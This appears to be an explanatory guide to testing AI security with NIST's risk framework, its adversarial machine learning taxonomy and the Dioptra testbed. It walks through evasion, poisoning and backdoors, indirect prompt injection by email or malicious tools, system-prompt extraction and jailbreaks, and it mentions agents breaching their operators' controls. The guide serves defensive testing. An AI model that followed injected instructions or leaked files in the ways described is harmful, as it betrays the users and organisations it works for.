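# Testing AI security and resilience with NIST's attack taxonomy and Dioptra

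## What NIST means by measuring AI security

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Three of its products relate to the security of artificial intelligence (AI): a general framework for managing AI risk, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems, and Dioptra, an open-source program for running attack experiments. Testers use them to find out whether an AI system keeps working correctly when someone tries to make it fail.

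Attacks on AI differ from ordinary computer break-ins because the attacker may not need to break into anything. A machine learning system learns its behavior from data, so anyone who can tamper with that data or choose the system's input can influence what it does. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and defenses against them. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites well-known cases in which altered images caused a vision system to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, or a self-driving car to steer toward the oncoming lane.

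Suppose a car has a classifier that labels camera images of road signs, for example as "stop" or "speed limit 50", and an office has an AI assistant that reads an employee's email, drafts replies, opens files and sends messages. Without needing a password, an attacker could put a printed sticker on a sign or send the employee an email containing hidden instructions for the assistant.

### The framework and Measure 2.7

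NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organization that builds, buys or runs AI. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, and it divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture. Map covers working out what the system is for, who it might harm and how. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks identified under Map, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them, including response and recovery. Each function is divided into categories and subcategories, and each subcategory describes an outcome to reach without prescribing how to reach it.

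Measure 2.7, the subcategory on security, is a single sentence that calls for the organization to evaluate and document the security and resilience of the AI system "as identified in the MAP function". The reference to Map leaves the organization to decide which security risks its own system has. Measure 2.7 doesn't specify any attacks, metrics, number of trials or threshold. A company that spent an afternoon typing known trick prompts into its office assistant and one that hired an outside team for six months could both report that they had carried out Measure 2.7.

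Neighboring subcategories add some of the missing rigor. Under Measure 2.1, organizations should document their test sets, metrics and tools, and under Measure 2.3 they should show results from conditions similar to deployment. Measure 1.3 brings in people who did not build the system. Under Measure 1.1, organizations should record the risks they will not or cannot measure, which may be the most useful information for someone reading another company's report. NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions, which are voluntary too. Its security entry, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7* reproduces, includes red-teaming (having people attack the system on purpose) and tracking figures such as downtime, incident response times and the time an attacker needs to get past a defense.

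NIST deliberately doesn't set a risk tolerance, the level of risk that an organization is ready to bear, because the acceptable level depends on the use. A 2% error rate might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not in a car. The framework also says that experts have not agreed on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, so the lack of a standard test may not have been NIST's choice.

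The 2023 edition still appears to be current. NIST had planned a formal review by 2028, but in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told the agency to revise the framework sooner and to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Measure 2.7 mentions none of these subjects, so the deletions alone would not change it. In August 2026 a notice on the framework's online copy, NIST's *Executive Summary*, still described the revision as in progress, and no report of a finished version seems to have appeared by November. Meanwhile, NIST has added to the framework through profiles, which adapt it to a technology or a sector. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's home page, lists a generative AI profile from July 2024 and a concept note from April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure.

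### "Super intelligence" in official documents

NIST's newest publications call AI "super intelligence" or "SI". An executive order of late September 2026 told federal agencies to use these terms instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their official papers, except where a statute is involved. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order defines the new term as the same technologies that the federal legal definition of AI already covers, but also asks officials to develop a possible new definition within 60 days. Under Marine Corps guidance reported in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the new name does not change requirements on security, privacy and acquisition.

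Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) confirms that NIST has adopted the usage. The term now also heads NIST's general topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), which first went up nine years before the order. The usage is a little awkward because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. In a NIST title, "SI" means AI, however capable the system is. Anyone searching the agency's publications needs to use both terms.

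NIST's center for evaluating advanced AI models has changed its name twice, so older evaluations carry older names. It was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) still used that name at the end of May 2026. By October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint paper by NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its work looks much the same under the new name. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes CAISSI as a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities.

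### Secure, resilient, robust

Measure 2.7 names two properties, security and resilience. NIST defines them separately from each other and from robustness, which test reports often add as if all three meant the same thing. A system is secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and use. This means secrets stay secret, outsiders cannot corrupt data or results, and people can use the system when they need it. A system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or can keep functioning through them and "degrade safely and gracefully" where it must. NIST also defines resilience more briefly as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. A system is robust if it maintains its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances".

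Suppose the road-sign classifier reads 98% of signs correctly in sunshine and 97% in rain, at dusk or through a dirty lens. It is robust by NIST's definition, at least across those conditions. Then somebody puts a carefully designed sticker on a stop sign, and the classifier reads it as a speed limit. The attack worked, so on this evidence the classifier isn't secure. However, the car's software compares every reading with a stored map. It flags the mismatch, slows the car and relies on the map alone until the classifier passes a check an hour later. The car is resilient because it lost a function safely and then recovered it. This resilience belongs to the car as a whole, since the classifier on its own would have kept misreading the sign.

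NIST describes security and resilience as related but distinct. Security includes resilience, along with measures to avoid attacks, protect against them and respond to them. By that description, a system can be resilient without being secure, but it cannot be fully secure if it cannot recover. In practice, the two need separate tests because the share of attacks that succeed does not show how long repairs take.

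Security researchers use "robustness" in a narrower sense than the framework does. Vassilev and colleagues take their concept of robustness from the framework, but they also describe it as the ability to withstand security and privacy attacks. The 97% in rain is evidence of robustness in the framework's sense but almost no evidence of robustness to attacks, because raindrops aren't arranged to do the most damage, as an attacker's changes would be. When a vendor calls a model robust, it is worth asking what it is robust against.

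### A taxonomy and a testbed

The taxonomy gives testers a common set of names for attacks. Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The March 2025 edition is the latest final version. NIST (2026) released a draft successor focused on agents on November 9, with comments open until December 18.

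Dioptra runs the experiments. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular testbed in which researchers can swap one dataset, model, attack or defense for another and see what changes. The taxonomy makes no recommendation on acceptable risk, and Dioptra reports experimental results without setting a pass mark.

### The machine learning behind the tests

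Most attacks on AI exploit how models learn, so a tester needs a basic understanding of that process. A modern model is usually a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called parameters, written collectively as θ. The road-sign classifier's input x is the pixel values of a photograph. The classifier computes a probability for every possible label and returns the most probable one.

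Training is the search for good values of θ. Developers collect examples for which they know the right label y, and they choose a loss, a formula that turns the model's error on an example into a number. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x, θ)

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right label. If the classifier gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.11. If it confidently picks another label and gives "stop" only 0.1, the loss rises to about 2.30.

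The gradient of the loss, written ∇θ L, lists how fast the loss would rise or fall with a tiny change in each parameter. Training software uses it to move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇θ L

where η is the size of the step. It repeats this over a great many examples until the loss stops falling by much.

An attacker can use the same calculation to change the picture instead of the model, by keeping θ fixed, computing the gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇x L, and shifting each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Because the attack can shift thousands of pixels at once, changes too faint for a person to see may be enough to change the model's output from "stop" to something else. This is evasion, which means altering an input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output.

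A language model is also a neural network, but it works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. Training can use the same loss as before, with the actual next token in place of the label. When a user asks the model to summarize an email, the model receives the request and the email as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark the boundary between them and train the model to respect it, but the model's arithmetic doesn't enforce it. Attackers can therefore get the model to follow instructions hidden in an email, which is called indirect prompt injection.

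NIST, NSA and CISA describe a typical AI agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that lets it take a range of actions. When the office assistant's model outputs a text command, such as one to send a message, the scaffolding executes it and feeds the result back to the model as text. A successful attack on the assistant may therefore send a confidential file to a stranger, whereas an attack on the road-sign classifier produces a wrong label.

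### What makes a number a measurement

If the classifier's developers announce that it is "62% secure", nobody can check or compare the figure until they say what it is 62% of. A usable definition might be robust accuracy, which is the share of test images the classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack has changed each pixel by at most a stated amount, ε. Changing the set of images, the attack or ε changes the quantity being measured, even if it is still called robust accuracy.

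The written procedure has to specify what the definition leaves open, including how many steps the attack takes along the gradient, whether it restarts from another point if it fails, and which version of the software ran it. More steps would be expected to lower accuracy. In an invented example, a ten-step attack might leave 62% of the images correctly labelled, while a hundred-step attack leaves 48%. Two companies with identical classifiers could therefore report values for "robust accuracy at ε" that differ by 14 points.

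Repeatability is agreement between results when the same team repeats a test under the same conditions. The classifier's results should be repeatable if the team fixes the random choices in its software. The assistant's results may vary more. If the team sends it the same malicious email 50 times on Monday and 50 times on Tuesday, it might follow the email's instructions 12 times on Monday and 17 times on Tuesday by chance alone. Reproducibility is agreement between results when a different team or setup carries out the test. It is harder to achieve and more informative, because a second team will run into problems with anything the first team forgot to write down. Computer scientists have not always used the two words in the same way, so a test report ought to define them.

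NIST also asks for measures of uncertainty alongside test results. If 620 of 1,000 randomly chosen images survive the attack, the usual calculation gives 62%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points, at the 95% confidence level. That range covers only chance variation in which images were selected for the test set. NIST also asks for test processes that are "objective, repeatable, or scalable", wording that a process could satisfy by being scalable alone.

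A measurement can pass all of these checks and still be a poor guide to security. The framework notes that laboratory results may differ from the risks in real use, and under Map it lists construct validation, which means checking that a metric reflects the property it stands for. For example, a test that makes faint changes to every pixel may reveal little about attacks that use stickers. Tests can also overstate robustness. An image is safe at a given ε only if no permitted alteration fools the classifier, but a test tries only the alterations its attack finds. On any given set of images, the measured robust accuracy can therefore equal or exceed the true figure, but cannot fall below it. A weak attack inflates the score, and rerunning it ten times narrows the margin of error without correcting the bias.

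## Choosing which attacks to test with the NIST taxonomy

Nobody can test a system against every known attack. Researchers posted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, according to NIST's taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The March 2025 edition classifies attacks along five dimensions. A tester can go through these dimensions for a particular system to work out which attacks are possible and which of those matter. The answers make up a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

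### The five dimensions

Testers first identify whether the system is predictive or generative. Predictive AI outputs a label, score or forecast, as the road-sign classifier does. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, as the office assistant does with its language model. Some systems are both. For example, a language model used only to sort customer reviews into positive and negative is a generative model doing predictive work, so its testers should read both halves of the taxonomy. The same categories apply whether the data is images, text or sound.

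The life-cycle stage is either training or deployment. Poisoning (tampering with training data or model parameters) happens during training. Evasion happens during deployment, as do most attempts to extract private information. With generative AI, one company often trains the model, another fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use) and a third builds the application. The company that builds the office assistant can test the deployed system but may never see the training data.

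An attacker may aim to break a system's availability, integrity or privacy. An availability attack stops people from getting timely use of the system. An integrity attack makes the system produce outputs that serve the attacker, such as "speed limit 50" for a stop sign. A privacy attack extracts restricted information, which may be personal data or the model's own parameters. Security specialists usually call this a breach of confidentiality, and Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that their field uses "privacy" more broadly. With generative AI, an attacker may also aim for misuse, which means getting around the developer's limits on a model's outputs.

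For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. The attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use, or the source code, or may only be able to send queries and read the answers. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can add training images but cannot choose their labels. For generative AI, they add resource control, the ability to change outside material that the model reads while it works. Anyone who can email an employee has resource control over the office assistant.

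An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. Few real attackers know that much, but testers assume it to find out how the system performs in the worst case. NIST's definition also covers adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defense. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Everything in between is gray-box, including an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data.

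An attacker can also learn more about a model through model extraction. The attacker sends the model many queries, uses the answers to build a copy that behaves like the original, and then uses the copy to design stronger attacks. A company that tests only against black-box attackers therefore assumes that its model will stay secret.

### The goals and their identifiers

The March 2025 edition gives each attack an identifier that begins with "NISTAML". The first two digits after the point mark a group, and the third marks an attack. The index has 36 entries but only 23 different attack identifiers, because some attacks appear more than once.

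| Group | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (.01) | Model poisoning (.011), clean-label poisoning (.012), data poisoning (.013), energy-latency (.014) | Data poisoning (.013), indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018) |
| Integrity (.02) | Clean-label poisoning (.012), clean-label backdoor (.021), evasion (.022), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), black-box evasion (.025), model poisoning (.026) | Data poisoning (.013), indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), misaligned outputs (.027) |
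| Privacy (.03) | Model extraction (.031), reconstruction (.032), membership inference (.033), property inference (.034) | Indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018), backdoor poisoning (.023), membership inference (.033), prompt extraction (.035), leaking information from user interactions (.036), training data attacks (.037), data extraction (.038), compromising connected resources (.039) |
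| Misuse (.04) | None | Prompt injection (.018) |
| Supply chain (.05) | Model poisoning (.051) | Model poisoning (.051) |

In a clean-label attack, the attacker cannot change the labels on the training data. An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make a model consume extra power or time. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, property inference reveals something about the training data as a whole, and reconstruction recovers the data itself.

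Unlike the other categories, supply chain describes a route into the system rather than a goal. Someone who tampers with a model before a company downloads it might want to cause wrong outputs or steal data, for example, so a tester who records the attacker's goal as "supply chain" hasn't identified the goal.

The index also doesn't fully match the rest of the document. In NIST's diagram of attacks on generative AI, the misuse group includes data poisoning and fine-tuning circumvention, where an attacker trains a model further to remove its developer's restrictions. Neither appears under misuse in the index, and fine-tuning circumvention has no identifier. A June 2025 note on the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues also lists an error on page x, where the index begins. Anyone copying the identifiers into a database should check NIST's list of corrections first.

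### Likelihood and acceptable risk

The taxonomy contains no estimates of how likely each attack is and, like NIST's risk framework, lets each organization decide how much risk to accept. Vassilev and colleagues drew mainly on research papers and conversations with experts, so an attack's inclusion in the index shows that researchers have studied it but doesn't show that criminals use it. They describe the whole list as a starting point. It excludes ordinary cyberattacks and failures that involve no attacker.

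The NIST taxonomy describes black-box attacks as the most practical because the attacker needs only the interface that everyone else uses. Poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The real poisoning cases it describes involved Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-checking service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from new data after release. Attackers can't poison a model this way if it stops learning when its developer releases it.

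NIST's caution seems right, because no single probability would fit every system. Without one, though, two competent testers can start from the same index and finish with different lists of tests. Each therefore needs to write down their estimates of how often attackers will try and how much harm a successful attack would do, along with the success rate the organization is prepared to accept.

The frequency estimate can matter more than the test result. Suppose a company's employees receive a million emails a year from outside, and a test finds that hidden instructions get the office assistant to misbehave 5% of the time. If one email in 10,000 contains such instructions, the company can expect about five successful attacks a year. If only one in 100,000 does, it can expect one every two years. The attack success rate is 5% in both cases, so the test can't show which one applies.

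Data on attack frequency exist, but they are hard to use. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data. Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning (a tool that feeds an agent malicious instructions) in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged. Because this is a share of flagged servers, it doesn't show how likely a company is to install a bad one. Ox also sells protection against such attacks. Testers can use the figure as a reason to include malicious tools in the plan, but not as an estimate of how often such attacks occur.

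### A test plan for the road-sign classifier

The plan starts with a description of the system. Suppose a supplier downloads a general image model and trains it further on the supplier's own photographs and a public collection of road-sign images. The classifier runs inside the car. It doesn't learn from images taken on the road, and it changes only when the manufacturer sends a software update.

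The attacker wants cars to misread signs, which is an integrity goal. They can put stickers on signs but cannot change individual pixels inside the car's computer. They may also have added images to the public collection before training. Since anyone can buy the car and try to copy the model out of it, the supplier should assume that the attacker has the parameters. This is a gray-box attacker under NIST's definitions, because the supplier's own photographs are still secret. Keeping them secret hardly helps the defense, though, because an attacker needs only the parameters to compute which changes to an image will raise the loss.

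The supplier should also assume that the attacker knows the car compares each reading with a stored map. Such an attacker would choose a sign missing from the map, perhaps a temporary one at roadworks.

| Rank | Test | Identifier | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stickers designed with a copy of the model | .022 | The attack is cheap, needs no access to the supplier and could cause a crash |
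| 2 | A backdoor planted through the public images | .023, .021 | It would affect every car, but the attacker must act before training and later put the trigger on a sign |
| 3 | A backdoor already present in the downloaded model | .051 | The harm is the same, but the attacker must first compromise the model's source |
| 4 | Poisoning that makes the classifier misread a few chosen signs | .024, .012 | The attack takes similar effort and affects fewer places |
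| 5 | Stickers designed without a copy of the model | .025 | This attacker is weaker than the one in the top-ranked test |

The last test is still useful as a check. An attacker with a copy of the model could also use any sticker designed without a copy, so if the black-box stickers fool the classifier more often, the supplier has probably made a mistake in the top-ranked test.

The supplier can then record why it dropped each of the remaining identifiers. A test of model extraction (.031) would add little, because the plan already assumes the attacker has the model. Reconstruction, membership inference and property inference (.032 to .034) would reveal only facts about photographs of public road signs. The supplier should put these tests back in the plan if the photographs also show faces or license plates.

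Energy-latency attacks (.014) can do little here because this classifier does nearly the same arithmetic on every image. The supplier can confirm this by timing it on varied images. Most model poisoning attacks (.011 and .026) target federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send in updates, but this supplier trains the model in one place. If the manufacturer later has its cars train the model on the road, both model poisoning attacks become relevant again.

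Data poisoning aimed at availability (.013) would make the classifier worse at reading signs in general. The supplier's ordinary accuracy test ought to catch this before release, so it doesn't need a separate attack test. The taxonomy doesn't cover someone painting over a sign or stealing the key that the manufacturer uses to sign updates. Both are real risks, but other teams should test for them.

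### A test plan for the office assistant

Suppose a company rents a language model from its developer over the internet. The company writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before each conversation, and connects the model to employees' mailboxes, shared files and a tool for sending messages. The assistant has the permissions of the employee using it, and it sends some messages without anyone checking them.

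NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, published in January 2026, distinguishes three kinds of risk particular to agents: an agent may read hostile data, run on an insecure model, or take harmful actions without an attacker's involvement. A threat model describes an attacker's goals and knowledge, so it covers only the first two. The company also needs to test for harmful actions that involve no attacker, but those tests belong in a separate plan.

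The two plans may deal with identical events. If the assistant sends a confidential file to a stranger because an email told it to, the company has suffered an attack. If it sends the same file without any such instruction, NIST, NSA and CISA would call the event a control incident, meaning a significant action by an agent that breaches its operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. To tell the two apart, the company has to keep the emails the assistant read.

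The main attacker is an outsider who can send email. They can probably rent the same model to practice on but don't know the system prompt, so they have only partial (gray-box) knowledge of the system. The company should also consider an employee who types requests directly to the assistant, and the maker of an add-on tool.

| Rank | Test | Identifier and goal | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
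| 1 | An email makes the assistant send a confidential file outside the company | .015, .036, .039; privacy | Anyone can send an email, and the company can't get the secret back |
| 2 | An email makes the assistant send false or malicious messages in the employee's name | .015; integrity | The attacker needs the same access, and the harm can spread to contacts |
| 3 | An add-on tool contains hidden instructions | No exact match, nearest .015; privacy or integrity | The company must install the tool first, but then every user is exposed |
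| 4 | An employee gets the assistant to reveal restricted information or its system prompt | .018, .035; privacy | The company knows its employees, and permissions should limit the damage |
| 5 | An email stops the assistant from working | .015; availability | Employees can read their own email in the meantime |

The messages in the second test can spread by themselves. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* describes an example from the taxonomy in which a model reads an email with instructions to send malicious emails to everyone in the user's contact list. If the recipients use similar assistants, the attack could spread to their contacts too.

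The malicious tool is hard to classify. It reaches the company through the supply chain, but the only attack in NIST's supply chain group is model poisoning, and the tool doesn't change the model. The nearest match is indirect prompt injection (.015), because the assistant reads the tool's text while working for its user. But a report that listed the result only under .015 would mix it with results for emails, even though an attacker can email anyone and a malicious tool works only if the company installs it.

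The employee ranks below these outsiders because of how the company set up permissions. If the assistant can open only the files the employee can already open, tricking it gains the employee nothing. If it could open everyone's files, this test would rank first. NIST's October 2026 principles for agent identity, which Biometric Update summarizes, also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. The company should therefore test the permissions directly as well as the model's responses.

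The company cannot test for most of the attacks on training, because it cannot inspect the developer's data for poisoning (.013, .023, .024, .037) or check whether someone tampered with the model before the company received access (.051). It can ask the developer for evidence and should record these risks as untested if none arrives. Membership inference and data extraction (.033, .038) also concern the developer's training data, but they become the company's problem if it fine-tunes the model on old emails, since the model might then repeat parts of them.

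The company also leaves misuse (also .018) to the developer. An employee might try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has restricted, but could do the same with a public chatbot. A company offering the assistant to the public would have much more reason to test for misuse. "Misaligned outputs" (.027) sounds like a result rather than a technique, so the testers can record such outputs during the integrity test instead of running a separate one.

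Another team could reasonably dispute the judgments behind both rankings. A hospital that relies on its assistant to pass on urgent messages might move the availability test from last place to first. Such differences are harmless if the report includes the reasons for the ranking, because readers can then see that the hospital and the office ranked their tests for different uses.

### Reporting results with the identifiers

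Cisco, two of whose employees co-wrote the 2025 edition, presents the index as an easier way for outside documents to refer to attacks. It works well for this purpose because a reader who sees NISTAML.024 can find the passage on targeted poisoning within seconds, whatever name the tester used. Problems arise when a report uses an identifier as its only description of a test.

Two companies can both correctly report "NISTAML.018, attack success rate 4%" after testing different things, because the taxonomy lists prompt injection, the attack with that identifier, under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. If one company had employees try to get the assistant to reveal its system prompt, and the other had them try to make it write instructions for a crime, comparing the two figures would be meaningless.

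Model poisoning causes the opposite problem because it has three identifiers: .011 when the attack targets availability, .026 when it targets integrity, and .051 when it comes through the supply chain, whatever the attacker's goal. Someone searching for .026 would miss a poisoned model that another team had filed under .051, even if both attacks produced the same wrong labels.

The identifiers are just as inconsistent about the attacker's knowledge. Black-box evasion has its own identifier (.025), while .022 covers evasion in general. No identifier for poisoning or prompt injection shows how much the attacker knew. Many researchers would call the attacker with a copy of the road-sign classifier white-box, but NIST's definition makes them gray-box because they lack the training data. Because these labels can mislead, it is safer to list what the attacker had access to.

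Researchers also disagree about how to classify attacks. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that the company merged prompt injection and jailbreaks in its own taxonomy because the distinction was difficult to apply. Cisco expects five researchers sorting the hardest cases to give different answers. In NIST's index, a jailbreak typed by a user has no separate identifier and goes under .018. The shared label hides the disagreement, which may still affect which prompts each team puts in its test set.

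A short description fixes most of this. For the top-ranked test of the office assistant, the company could report:

- Attack: indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015, March 2025 edition
- Goal: privacy
- Access: the attacker can send emails to the employee but cannot change files or tools
- Knowledge: the attacker can rent the same model but has not seen the system prompt
- Success: a file marked for the test arrives at an address outside the company

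The definition of success is easy to overlook. Another team might count an attack as successful when the assistant drafts the message, even if a filter stops it from being sent. That team would report a higher attack success rate for an identical assistant. Readers need the description, not just the identifier, to see this difference.

### Editions and the 2026 draft

Reports should name which edition of the taxonomy they used because the categories have changed. NIST (2019) published a first draft taxonomy in October 2019 and withdrew it in March 2023, when Vassilev and colleagues released the first public draft of the current series. The finished version, published in January 2024, had no index, so a 2024 test report cannot contain NISTAML identifiers unless somebody added them later.

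The March 2025 edition changed the generative AI part most. It renamed the "abuse" group "misuse" to cover a wider range of exploits and match other standards, Vassilev told SC Media. The group now includes jailbreaks and fine-tuning circumvention. The edition also divided supply chain attacks into data poisoning and model poisoning, and added sections on agents and benchmarks. A reader comparing "abuse" results from 2024 with "misuse" results from 2025 should check which attacks each group contained.

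In November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition, which covers agents. It is numbered SP 2400-102e2026 instead of NIST AI 100-2. NIST says it has two indexes, one for attacks on AI generally and a new one called the "Agentic SI Attacks Taxonomy index".

The separate index for agents matters to anyone testing one, because the 2025 edition's index doesn't distinguish an attack on a chatbot from an attack on an assistant that can send files. That edition treats agents as one kind of generative AI system and gives them a short section of their own. A company that wants a better match for the malicious tool can look first in the agent index. If it doesn't find one, it has until December 18 to send NIST a comment.

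For now, a tester should keep the March 2025 identifiers as the main reference and list any draft identifiers beside them, marked as draft and dated. NIST may rename, merge or renumber entries after it reads the comments, so a report that used only the draft identifiers could point to the wrong attack a few months later.

### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

Two other catalogs overlap with NIST's. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, maintains ATLAS, a collection of case studies and of the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes lists of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models and for agents.

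NIST's categories help a tester define one attack precisely, while ATLAS is better for following an attack from beginning to end. With the office assistant, for example, the attacker might look up an employee's address, send the email, and get the assistant to search for a file and send it out. A defender could stop the attack at any of these steps. ATLAS also has evidence from real incidents, and Vassilev and colleagues cite it for the poisoning of VirusTotal.

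An OWASP list is the quickest to use because a development team can check its ten items in an afternoon. But the list reflects what its compilers consider important across many applications, so it cannot replace a ranking made for one system. The two lists would be of little use to the supplier of the road-sign classifier, because the classifier contains neither a language model nor an agent.

OWASP also offers AIVSS, a method for scoring the security risks of agents. OWASP expects to update the method and has published a table linking version 0.8 to AIUC-1, another framework for AI agents. Scores can make a company's ranking more consistent, since every tester has to answer the same questions, but they don't show how often attackers try or what a particular leak would cost.

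The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticizes all three catalogs. It finds that ATLAS and the OWASP lists have limited coverage of the AI life cycle, agents and the connection between attacks and harmful content, and it notes that NIST doesn't claim its taxonomy is exhaustive. These criticisms are fair, but Cisco is also promoting its own framework, which fills some of the gaps but adds another set of names to translate.

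Organizations already combine several of these sources. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviewed the comments that NIST received on agent security. Its summary lists ATLAS, the OWASP lists and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework among the frameworks cited, and doesn't mention the NIST taxonomy. The summary may be incomplete, but it gives no sign that organizations commonly use the NISTAML identifiers to communicate with each other. A tester can make a report easier for other organizations to understand by giving the matching ATLAS or OWASP entry next to NIST's.

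### The Cyber AI Profile and control overlays

NIST has other documents on what organizations should do about attacks. One is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, or Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft from December 2025. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists security outcomes that any organization might aim for. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense and resisting attacks carried out with AI. Only the part on securing AI systems overlaps much with the taxonomy.

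The Profile gives each outcome, such as detecting unusual activity, a proposed priority from 1 to 3. These priorities do not rank attacks, and neither does the taxonomy. A company might give detection the highest priority and still not know which attacks its monitoring should detect.

The taxonomy can fill this gap. For the office assistant, the company could run its top-ranked email attack and count how often the file leaks and how many of those leaks its monitoring detects. If 10 of 200 emails succeed and the monitoring detects 6 of those 10, the attack success rate is 5% and the detection rate among successful attacks is 60%. The attack success rate relates to the Profile's protection outcomes, and the detection rate relates to its detection outcomes.

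Control overlays are more specific. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalog of security and privacy controls, which are safeguards such as access limits and activity logs. An overlay selects the controls that suit a particular technology and adapts them. NIST is preparing overlays for AI, called COSAiS, and scheduled an update on them for a January 2026 workshop. The Technology Policy Institute found that the most common requests in the comments included standardized evaluation and an overlay or profile specifically for agents.

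A threat model lets a company check whether a control from such an overlay helps. Suppose the control blocks the assistant from sending files to addresses the employee has never written to. The company can run the same 200 emails with the control off and then on, keeping the attacker's goal and access fixed. It should then let the attacker learn about the control and try again, perhaps by first getting the employee to reply to a harmless message. If the control stops the original emails but not the new ones, it has only forced the attacker to send one extra email.

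## Building a repeatable experiment in Dioptra

The supplier of the road-sign classifier now knows which attacks to test, but its top-ranked test still leaves many choices open. A sticker might cover 2% of a sign or 10%, and the supplier may want to compare several defenses, models and sets of photographs. The *Motivation* section of NIST's Dioptra documentation describes a "combinatorial explosion" of attacks, defenses, models and datasets. Dioptra runs each combination as a separate job and records its settings, so the supplier can later trace each result to the settings that produced it.

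According to NIST's *Workflow Architecture*, Dioptra is mainly a platform for running the user's own code, which has to be in Python, in an organized and reproducible way. The supplier therefore has to write the attack, the defense and the scoring formula, or import them from an existing package.

### How a job moves through Dioptra

An engineer who wants to test stickers that cover 5% of each sign can start the job from a web page or from a script that uses Dioptra's Python client. Either way, the request goes to Dioptra's application programming interface (API), the set of commands that other software uses to control it.

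According to NIST's *Architecture Overview*, the API then places the job in a queue, which runs on an open-source program called Redis. A worker monitoring the queue picks up the job and runs it. Each worker is a Docker container, which packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs. The worker saves its files and results in Dioptra's data storage, and the engineer retrieves them through the web page or the client.

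All of this can run on one laptop, though NIST warns that the laptop's limited computing power will restrict the experiments. A larger installation can run the workers on machines with GPUs, the processors that handle most neural network arithmetic. NIST officially tested the architecture on an Nvidia server with four GPUs, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*.

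Dioptra has its own vocabulary, which NIST's *Dioptra Components* defines.

| Term | Meaning | Example in the road-sign test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A Python function registered with Dioptra | The function that adds stickers |
| Plugin | A collection of Python files containing tasks | The attack code |
| Entrypoint | A reusable workflow that links tasks | Add stickers, classify the images, compute the score |
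| Job | One run of an entrypoint with particular settings | The run with 5% stickers |
| Experiment | A container for entrypoints and their jobs | All the sticker tests |
| Artifact | An output that a job has saved to disk | The images with stickers |
| Metric | A number recorded during a job | Robust accuracy |
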